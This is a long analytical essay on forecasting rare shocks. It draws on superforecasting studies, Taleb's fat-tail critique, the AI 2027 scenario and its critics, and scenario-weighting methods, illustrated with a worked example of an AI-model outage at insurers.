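Warnings can still be useful if forecasters are good enough at telling dangerous years from safe ones. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) estimates that to catch half of the events, superforecasters would also raise the alarm in about 16% of the cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in about 31%.

These figures come from questions where the event was reasonably likely. If they also held for an outage with a 1% yearly chance, then in 1,000 supplier-years with ten outages, superforecasters would give five correct warnings and 158 false ones. Only 3% of their warnings would be correct, compared with 1.6% for ordinary forecasters. A 3% chance of saving £50 million is worth £1.5 million, so the insurer should rent the £1 million backup whenever superforecasters warn of an outage. A warning from ordinary forecasters would be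 worth only £0.8 million, less than the backup costs. Better forecasting could therefore save the insurer money even when nearly all the warnings are false, provided that the skill carries over to rare events.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that much of the value of forecasting catastrophes comes from identifying what would precede them. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power grid at 1%. If the attack happened, this person might raise their estimate for a catastrophe to one in a thousand.

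But those numbers contradict each other. The chance of a catastrophe must be at least the chance of the attack multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe given the attack, which here is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. So the person's original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Checking forecasts against each other like this can expose a mistake before anything has happened, but it can't show that the corrected numbers are right.

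### Does forecasting skill carry over?

If forecasters who do well on ordinary questions also judge rare shocks well, the insurer could choose forecasters by their track records. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to test this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and had them try to persuade each other.

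The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the extreme outcomes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds.

Nobody could score those answers, so the organisers needed other incentives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions also rewarded participants for predicting what their peers would say. This second method, known as reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. It works best when more effort brings people closer to the truth. If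 nobody has much evidence, the easiest way to predict other forecasters is to start from the last published median, so estimates may converge without becoming more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

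| AI result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000, and the experts' figures would put it at about one in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide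 from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and did much better than members of the public. Individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

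Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe. This is the most relevant result for the insurer. We can't yet use track records to decide between the 3% and the 0.38%. The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for rare shocks, because nobody knows the right answers to the long-term questions. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

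In a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks similar groups about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median, and even at the slow doubling time of seven months, the record would pass the experts' median in only about four more weeks.

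The panel's error on this early result was in the same direction as the tournament's errors, though one result doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel also raised its average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale among superforecasters and from 7.9 to 8.1 among experts.

The panel's headline date for artificial general intelligence, a median of 2050, assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Experts gave this agreement an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The median also doesn't show how unsure the experts were. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements with each other each accounted for about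 half of the variation in forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated about next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated about when AI will match humans' general abilities. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed. The outage falls somewhere between these two cases. Skill at predicting one-day outages probably helps with predicting ten-day ones, because they involve the same engineers and machines, but it is less likely to help with predicting a lawsuit.

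### Are such probabilities worth stating?

Researchers disagree about whether forecasters should try to put a probability on extreme events at all. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue against single-number forecasts of outcomes with fat tails, where a few extreme cases make up most of the total. Taleb (2020) puts the tail exponent α for pandemics below 1, a range in which a pure power law has no finite average. Even with an α of about 1.13, he says, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a normally distributed quantity. He thinks planners should study how large the extremes can be, as the Dutch do when they design dams for the highest sea levels rather than the average.

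Tetlock and his colleagues replied that forecasting tournaments never set out to measure the tails. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of passing a threshold says little about how much harm to expect beyond it. For a threshold K, the contribution of events larger than K to the average loss is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from K to infinity. People who multiply a probability by the loss at the threshold leave out the integral, which can be the larger part.

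The insurer's £50 million saving is for an outage of exactly ten days, at £5 million a day. If durations follow the power law with an α of 1.25, outages that pass ten days last 50 days on average. The backup would then save an average of £250 million, and it would be worth buying if the yearly chance of such an outage were above 0.4%. Both forecasters' estimates are above that, so the insurer no longer needs to choose between them.

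Taleb's argument is weaker when something limits the loss. If every insurer could move to another supplier within 30 days, the average loss would be equivalent to about 20 days' outage and the threshold would be about 1%. An insurer can find out how long a move takes, perhaps more easily than it can estimate the probability, but pandemics and wars have no comparable limit.

Tetlock and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about events with roughly a 10–90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, their methods had average Brier scores 25–70% lower than those of competing methods, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become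 rarer, and that nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks.

They also argue that precaution depends on probabilities, even if people don't state them. A government can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so it has to decide which ones are too unlikely to act on. Taleb and his co-authors themselves distinguish real systemic risks from frivolous ones, which is difficult to do without judging how likely they are.

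A more precise probability is useful only if it crosses a threshold for action. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference, and usually it wouldn't. Tetlock and colleagues give a better example, in which a president raises their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% after a briefing on early warning signs. A change that large could justify buying masks. The insurer's thresholds of 0.4%, 1% and 2% depend on how bad the event could get, which is the question Taleb raises.

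Narayanan and Kapoor object to probability estimates of human extinction from AI for a different reason. They believe governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and that a probability can't justify such restrictions unless it is based on comparable cases or a tested theory. They don't object to companies using these estimates, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

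They also argue that scoring could never expose people who exaggerate tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. However, this assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Only around 1,000 of those would involve chances below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such questions could need only about 1,000.

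Exaggerated probabilities can be detected in principle. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, her estimates are probably too high. But there aren't hundreds of independent AI catastrophes to ask about, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about extinction. This shortage is less of a problem for outages, because analysts can include failures at many other suppliers.

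Hickman replies that probabilities make disagreements clearer than words such as "negligible", and that changes in them are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a useful forecast about a seemingly unique event, but it is only one case, chosen after the invasion. The probabilities were also well within the range in which forecasters have proved their skill.

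The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its AI scenarios. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that more data or probability calculations can't resolve deep uncertainty. That is a sensible reason not to assign a 20% probability to each of five broad futures, but most real problems combine risk and deep uncertainty. For example, checking where the backups run would improve an estimate of the damage from a ten-day outage, even though nobody can calculate the exact chance of one.

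The insurer can often act without settling the argument. If an annual test of its existing backup costs £20,000 and would save £50 million in an outage, the test is worth running if the yearly chance of an outage is above 0.04%, and even the lowest estimate from the power law is higher than that. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Deciding whether to buy the £1 million backup is harder, and refusing to state a probability doesn't make it easier.

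### Questions nobody asked

A forecaster could have a perfect record on 500 questions and still miss a shock because none of the questions was about it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that no benchmark measures deciding what to ask. Good Judgment sells forecasts and has an interest in saying so, but the point follows from how scores work. In the outage example, nobody would lose a point for failing to ask whether the backups share a data centre.

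A catch-all question can help a little. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a technology failure from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of, will stop more than half of the sector's claims for ten days. They can then compare this estimate with the total for the causes on their list. If the catch-all gets 2% and the listed causes add up to 0.6%, forecasters expect most of the danger to come from causes that aren't on the list, but engineers can't tell from these estimates what to check.

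Reviewers could also grade the questions themselves. At the end of each year, people who did not write them could list the ten most damaging failures in the sector and count how many the questions had covered. A low count would show that the question writers needed help, perhaps from the people who run the systems. The review would still miss any shock that hadn't yet happened.

### Warnings that change the outcome

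Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target. Chip companies planned around it because they expected to fall behind if they didn't, and this helped keep it true. Optimistic forecasts about AI may similarly attract funders and researchers, while pessimistic ones may discourage them.

A warning can worsen a forecaster's record by helping to prevent the event. Suppose the yearly chance of a ten-day outage is 30% if nobody acts. A forecaster says so, the regulator orders the developer to build a second data centre, and the chance falls to 3%. No outage follows. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0001 of someone who had said 1% all along.

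A forecaster whose warning could prompt a regulator to act can't always stay calibrated by predicting the regulator's response. Suppose the regulator acts only on forecasts of 10% or more, and acting cuts the chance of an outage from 30% to 3%. Any forecast of 10% or more then makes the true chance 3%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no number she could publish would be correct. If the regulator instead did more as the forecast rose, so that the chance fell steadily from 30% with a forecast of zero to 3% with a forecast of 30%, then a forecast of about 16% would be correct. But it would leave the sector with about that chance of an outage, while a forecast of 30% would cut the chance to 3%, so a well-calibrated warning isn't necessarily the one that prevents the most harm.

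Two forecasts describe the situation better, 30% if the regulator does nothing and 3% if it acts. But only one of these conditions can occur in any year, and if the warning prompts the regulator to act, nobody can test the 30% forecast. The Government Office for Science's scenarios, which leave out UK policy, have the same problem. If a department uses one to prevent a harm, nobody will observe the future it described.

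Disaster managers judge success differently. At an event described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting*, Juliette Kayyem argued that disasters will happen and that success means limiting the harm, for example to 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. This is a better goal than a low Brier score, but it is also hard to measure. Officials can count the 4,000 deaths but can only estimate how many people would have died without preparation.

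## How can scenarios and trend forecasts be combined?

Planners need scenarios to see how a shock could unfold and forecasts to judge how likely it is. They can combine the two by writing a scenario that follows trend lines, attaching forecasting questions to a set of scenarios, or weighting the scenarios to match a probability distribution. They can also look for actions that would help in every scenario, without assigning weights.

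### A story built on trend lines

The best-known story of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. For 2025 and 2026, it relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so the projected trends steepen, and *AI 2027* warns that progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

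In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-writer Eli Lifland explains that the compute forecasts came early and went straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later and mainly explained the writers' reasoning rather than shaping the story. Correcting a detailed narrative takes much longer than correcting a fitted line, and moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the writers made few changes.

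The writers learned from writing the story that they couldn't find a hopeful ending with realistic geopolitics if making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months, though they tried for a while.

The scenario includes shocks. In early 2027, China steals the leading company's model, which tightens the race, and later someone quits the company and leaks a memo about warning signs to the New York Times. The concentration of the most advanced work in one company amplifies the effect of the theft, because a single break-in gives China that work. The other main amplifier is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

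No trend line determines when the theft or the leak happens, so the writers had to rely on judgement and their exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game that starts in April 2027, after the theft. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

Lifland points out that a scenario built by choosing the most likely event for each month tends to leave out extraordinary events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the scenario will leave it out every month, even though there is a 67% chance of at least one such event over three years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few extraordinary events.

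### The dispute over the dates

The project published a model to support its dates, and the blogger and physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked it. The model estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task its best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extends METR's time horizons at 80% success. It gives about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

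T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

This total stays below T₀/α however large n gets. With the model's central values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 10%, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. As titotal notes, this would happen even if the horizon started at a nanosecond.

The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the target. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. From a time horizon of 15 minutes, measured in working hours, a steady doubling every 4.5 months takes about 45 months to reach the lower target and 73 to reach the higher one. The accelerating curve takes about 29 and 37 months. The model shortens all these times further because it assumes that AI will speed up research. The original version treated the 10% reduction in each doubling time as certain, but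 if the reduction were 5%, the curve would take 90 months to reach infinity.

To show how little the data constrain forecasts, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit them. Their predicted arrival dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

The project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It agreed about the six curves, admitted several errors and paid titotal $500. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic and making a few smaller changes moved the median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The reply still defends accelerating growth, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to expect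 the curve to bend upwards at some point if such an AI is coming, but it doesn't support a figure of 10% or show when the bend begins.

The reply also argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, and the exchange supports it, since titotal could find the errors only because the project had published its code. But readers of the story might not realise how much its date depended on judgement.

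### Grading the story

*AI 2027* contains so many figures that the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could check it against events. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Results varied widely. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

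The grade also depends on choices the writers made. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the writers preferred to average by category. METR's time horizons were at 104% of the pace of a central path from the project's model, but only 66% of the pace on a graph the project had published with an error.

Later that year, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the update dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks.

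The trend-based parts of the story have held up better than some of its political events. The writers judged the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 to be very accurate. In the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the writers found no sign that this had happened. A surprise government decision also can't be measured by its pace, as compute can when it grows at 75% of the predicted rate.

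The update also says that the project's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them clearer but rules out shocks that slow development, such as a government order to stop training after an accident. A planner would have to add those separately.

### Questions that tell scenarios apart

Scenarios are easier to test if each one comes with questions that forecasters can answer and someone can later score. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed giving each scenario a cluster of questions about the near future. The answers gradually indicate which scenario the world is moving towards. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a related method called conditional trees. Experts name earlier events that would change their estimate of a distant outcome, and each event becomes a branch with its own conditional forecast.

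Some questions are far more useful than others. Take the forecaster who put the yearly chance of a ten-day outage at 1%, and two questions she might ask (the figures are invented):

| Question | Chance of a yes | Outage chance after a yes | Outage chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will more than 80% of firms rent the model by 2028? | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Will most backups fail in the next surprise drill? | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

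Both rows average to 1%, as they must if her forecasts are consistent. The insurer should buy its backup if the chance is above 2%, and only a yes to the second question raises it that far. An analyst would find the first question in the adoption data, while the second is more likely to come from an engineer who doubts the backups.

A forecasting question can help distinguish two scenarios only if they imply different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. But it notes that someone could expect rapid benchmark gains and still think such AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. High scores would not settle a disagreement between that person and someone who expects such AI soon.

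*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an attempt to link scenarios directly to probabilities. Each participant wrote a five-stage scenario that ended with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In groups of three, they then considered questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage. If a participant's expected date barely changes until stage four, she would treat little in the first three stages as a warning.

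Nearly all of the 23 participants who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. In a second version, the organisers dropped some of the estimates that participants based on each other's scenarios, which the organisers considered an improvement. They also added forecasts for seven benchmarks, which was too many for the time available. The participants' feedback measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the estimates made anyone's forecasts more accurate.

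The number of paths through a tree also grows quickly as questions are added. Five yes-or-no questions produce 32 paths, and only one will happen, so nobody can score most of the conditional forecasts.

### Weights that match a distribution

Central banks have used both scenarios and probability distributions for decades, usually without connecting them. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Federal Reserve briefing of December 2018. One chart showed six alternative scenarios for the US economy, including a recession that begins in the financial system. Another showed a distribution of forecast errors, with a 5% chance that growth over the next year would fall at least 1.7 percentage points short of the staff forecast. Neither chart showed how likely the recession was or what might cause such a shortfall.

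Their solution, the Scenario Synthesis, starts by treating each scenario as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of every outcome if that scenario occurs. It takes the bank's existing distribution as a reference and assigns weights to the scenarios that are consistent with it. In symbols, the aim is roughly

w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₖpₖ(y) ≈ r(y),

where r(y) is the reference probability of outcome y, p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities under each scenario, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1.

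A simplified version for the AI outage has three scenarios. In "Spread", firms divide their work among several models. In "Shared", most firms rent one model that runs in several data centres. In "Single site", that model and most of the backups run in one data centre. The table gives invented probabilities for the longest outage of the year. These are higher than in the last section to keep the arithmetic simple.

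| Longest outage | Spread | Shared | Single site | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 90% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| One day to just under ten | 8% | 15% | 20% | 12.25% |
| Ten days or more | 2% | 5% | 20% | 5.75% |

Only weights of 50% for Spread, 35% for Shared and 15% for Single site reproduce the last column exactly. With a fourth scenario, several sets of weights could fit, and the analyst would need another rule for choosing between them, such as taking the set closest to the weights experts gave beforehand.

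The method can also reveal gaps in the scenarios, which Adrian and colleagues present as one of its uses. If the reference gave outages of ten days or more a 25% chance, no weighting of the scenarios could match it, because even Single site gives them only 20%. Someone would then have to write a worse scenario or explain why the reference is wrong.

The weights are only as reliable as the reference, and they can be very sensitive to it. Suppose the chance of an outage under a day stays at 82%. If the chance of ten days or more is 5% instead of 5.75%, the weight on Single site falls from 15% to about 7%. If that chance is 6.5%, the weight rises to about 23%. A bank can build its reference for economic growth from decades of forecast errors, but for ten-day AI outages the power law in the last section gave a range of 0.1% to 8% a year, which is far too wide to set these weights.

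Without a reliable reference, an analyst can still use the method in reverse. Suppose a regulator gives Single site a 40% weight and puts the chance of a ten-day outage in that scenario at 20%. She is then committed to at least an 8% chance of such an outage overall. If she considers 8% absurdly high, she has to lower the weight or the 20%. This makes her beliefs consistent but adds no evidence about outages.

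A reference distribution does exist for shocks that would show up in ordinary economic data. An economist could use a distribution for GDP growth to weight the IMF's scenario of a collapse in AI investment. But a banking crisis might reduce GDP by the same amount, and GDP data alone can't distinguish the two scenarios. The distribution also comes from years when AI investment was much smaller.

### Actions that hold up across scenarios

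Planners can sometimes act without agreeing on weights. In a critique of *AI 2027*, titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. The project agreed but added that such plans must also work if AI advances quickly.

In the outage example, the £20,000 annual test of an existing backup pays for itself in all three scenarios. The £1 million backup breaks even in Spread and pays for itself in the other two. An insurer can therefore do either without deciding which scenario is most likely.

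Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust looked for such actions in July 2026, when they brought 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that participants worked with a slow and a fast scenario for 2030, revised a list of proposals and voted on the most promising. In the discussions about the United States, they favoured taxing wealth generated by AI, expanding collective bargaining and reforming unemployment insurance. They also favoured expanding existing programmes such as Medicare, in case the fast scenario left no time to set up new ones.

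The votes are weaker evidence of robustness than a calculation for each scenario, because participants could vote for a proposal they expected to work in only one future. For example, participants in the US discussions generally prioritised training in both scenarios, while those in the global discussions were more likely to see it as suited to the slow one. Many participants also worried that the proposals might be too small for the fast scenario. This is a general risk of looking for actions that suit every future, because doing so favours modest ones.

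Planners can use triggers, preparing a larger response in advance and launching it when a specified indicator passes a threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest two indicators for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. They also suggest tying security measures to changes in capability and workforce policies to changes in the labour market.

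A trigger works only if someone can measure the indicator. METR's tasks in early 2026 were too short to show whether AI could complete projects that take several weeks. AI companies can best judge how much of their research is automated, but they may be reluctant to share the figure, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

Some groups at the Washington workshop wanted triggers that would automatically expand support such as unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically passed such policies only after a crisis. That is a serious political obstacle, though automatic rules would save a government from passing a new law during one. Choosing the indicator may be harder. In the slow scenario, as Partnership on AI describes it, people lose hours and steady income while the headline unemployment rate stays too low to prompt a response. A trigger tied to that rate would miss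 the harm, so planners would need to track hours and earnings as well.

### Weighting the outage

Some decisions depend on the weights given to the scenarios. Suppose a regulator could make the developer run a second data centre, which would cost £80 million a year and save the sector £1 billion in a ten-day outage. This is worth doing if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 8%, as it is in the Single site scenario but not in Spread or Shared.

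With no reliable reference distribution, a panel has to judge the weights. If it settles on the same 50%, 35% and 15%, the overall chance is

0.50 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.75%.

The second data centre isn't yet worth its cost. The "Single site" scenario has only 15% of the weight but contributes more than half of the risk, 3 of the 5.75 percentage points.

Then a one-hour fault takes down several backups along with the model. The panel's engineers think such a fault is three times as likely in Single site as in either of the other scenarios. They don't put the ratio higher because a bad software update could also take down a model and its backups even if they were in separate buildings. The panel updates the weights by multiplying each one by the relative likelihood of the warning sign, which gives 0.50, 0.35 and 0.45, and then dividing each result by their sum, 1.30.

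| Scenario | Weight before | Weight after | Outage chance | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 50% | 38.5% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Shared | 35% | 26.9% | 5% | 1.3 points |
| Single site | 15% | 34.6% | 20% | 6.9 points |

The overall chance rises to about 9%, and the second data centre becomes worth its cost. The panel could have agreed on this trigger before the fault happened. The calculation assumes that the fault changes only the weights. If the panel also learned from the fault that repairs take longer than expected, it would have to raise the 2%, 5% and 20% too.

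The inputs came from different places:

| Input | Main source |
|---|---|
| Outage chances of 2% and 5% | Trends, from records of shorter outages extended to ten days |
| The possibility of a single site | Stakeholders, because an engineer knew where her firm's backup ran |
| Outage chance of 20% in Single site | Judgement, helped by engineers' estimates of repair times |
| Weights of 50%, 35% and 15% | Judgement, guided by trends in how many firms share a model |
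| The warning sign | Stakeholders, who knew what a shared fault would look like |
| The threefold likelihood | Judgement |

The figures taken from trends affect the result least. If the 2% and 5% were both half as large, the updated chance would still be about 8%. But if the warning sign were only twice as likely in Single site, the chance would be 7.6% and the regulator should wait. Nobody can estimate that ratio precisely from a single fault.

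The regulator would do better to inspect the hosting contracts. The chance is 20% if the contracts show that the model and most of the backups share a building, and about 3% if they show otherwise. Either result is far enough from 8% to settle the decision.
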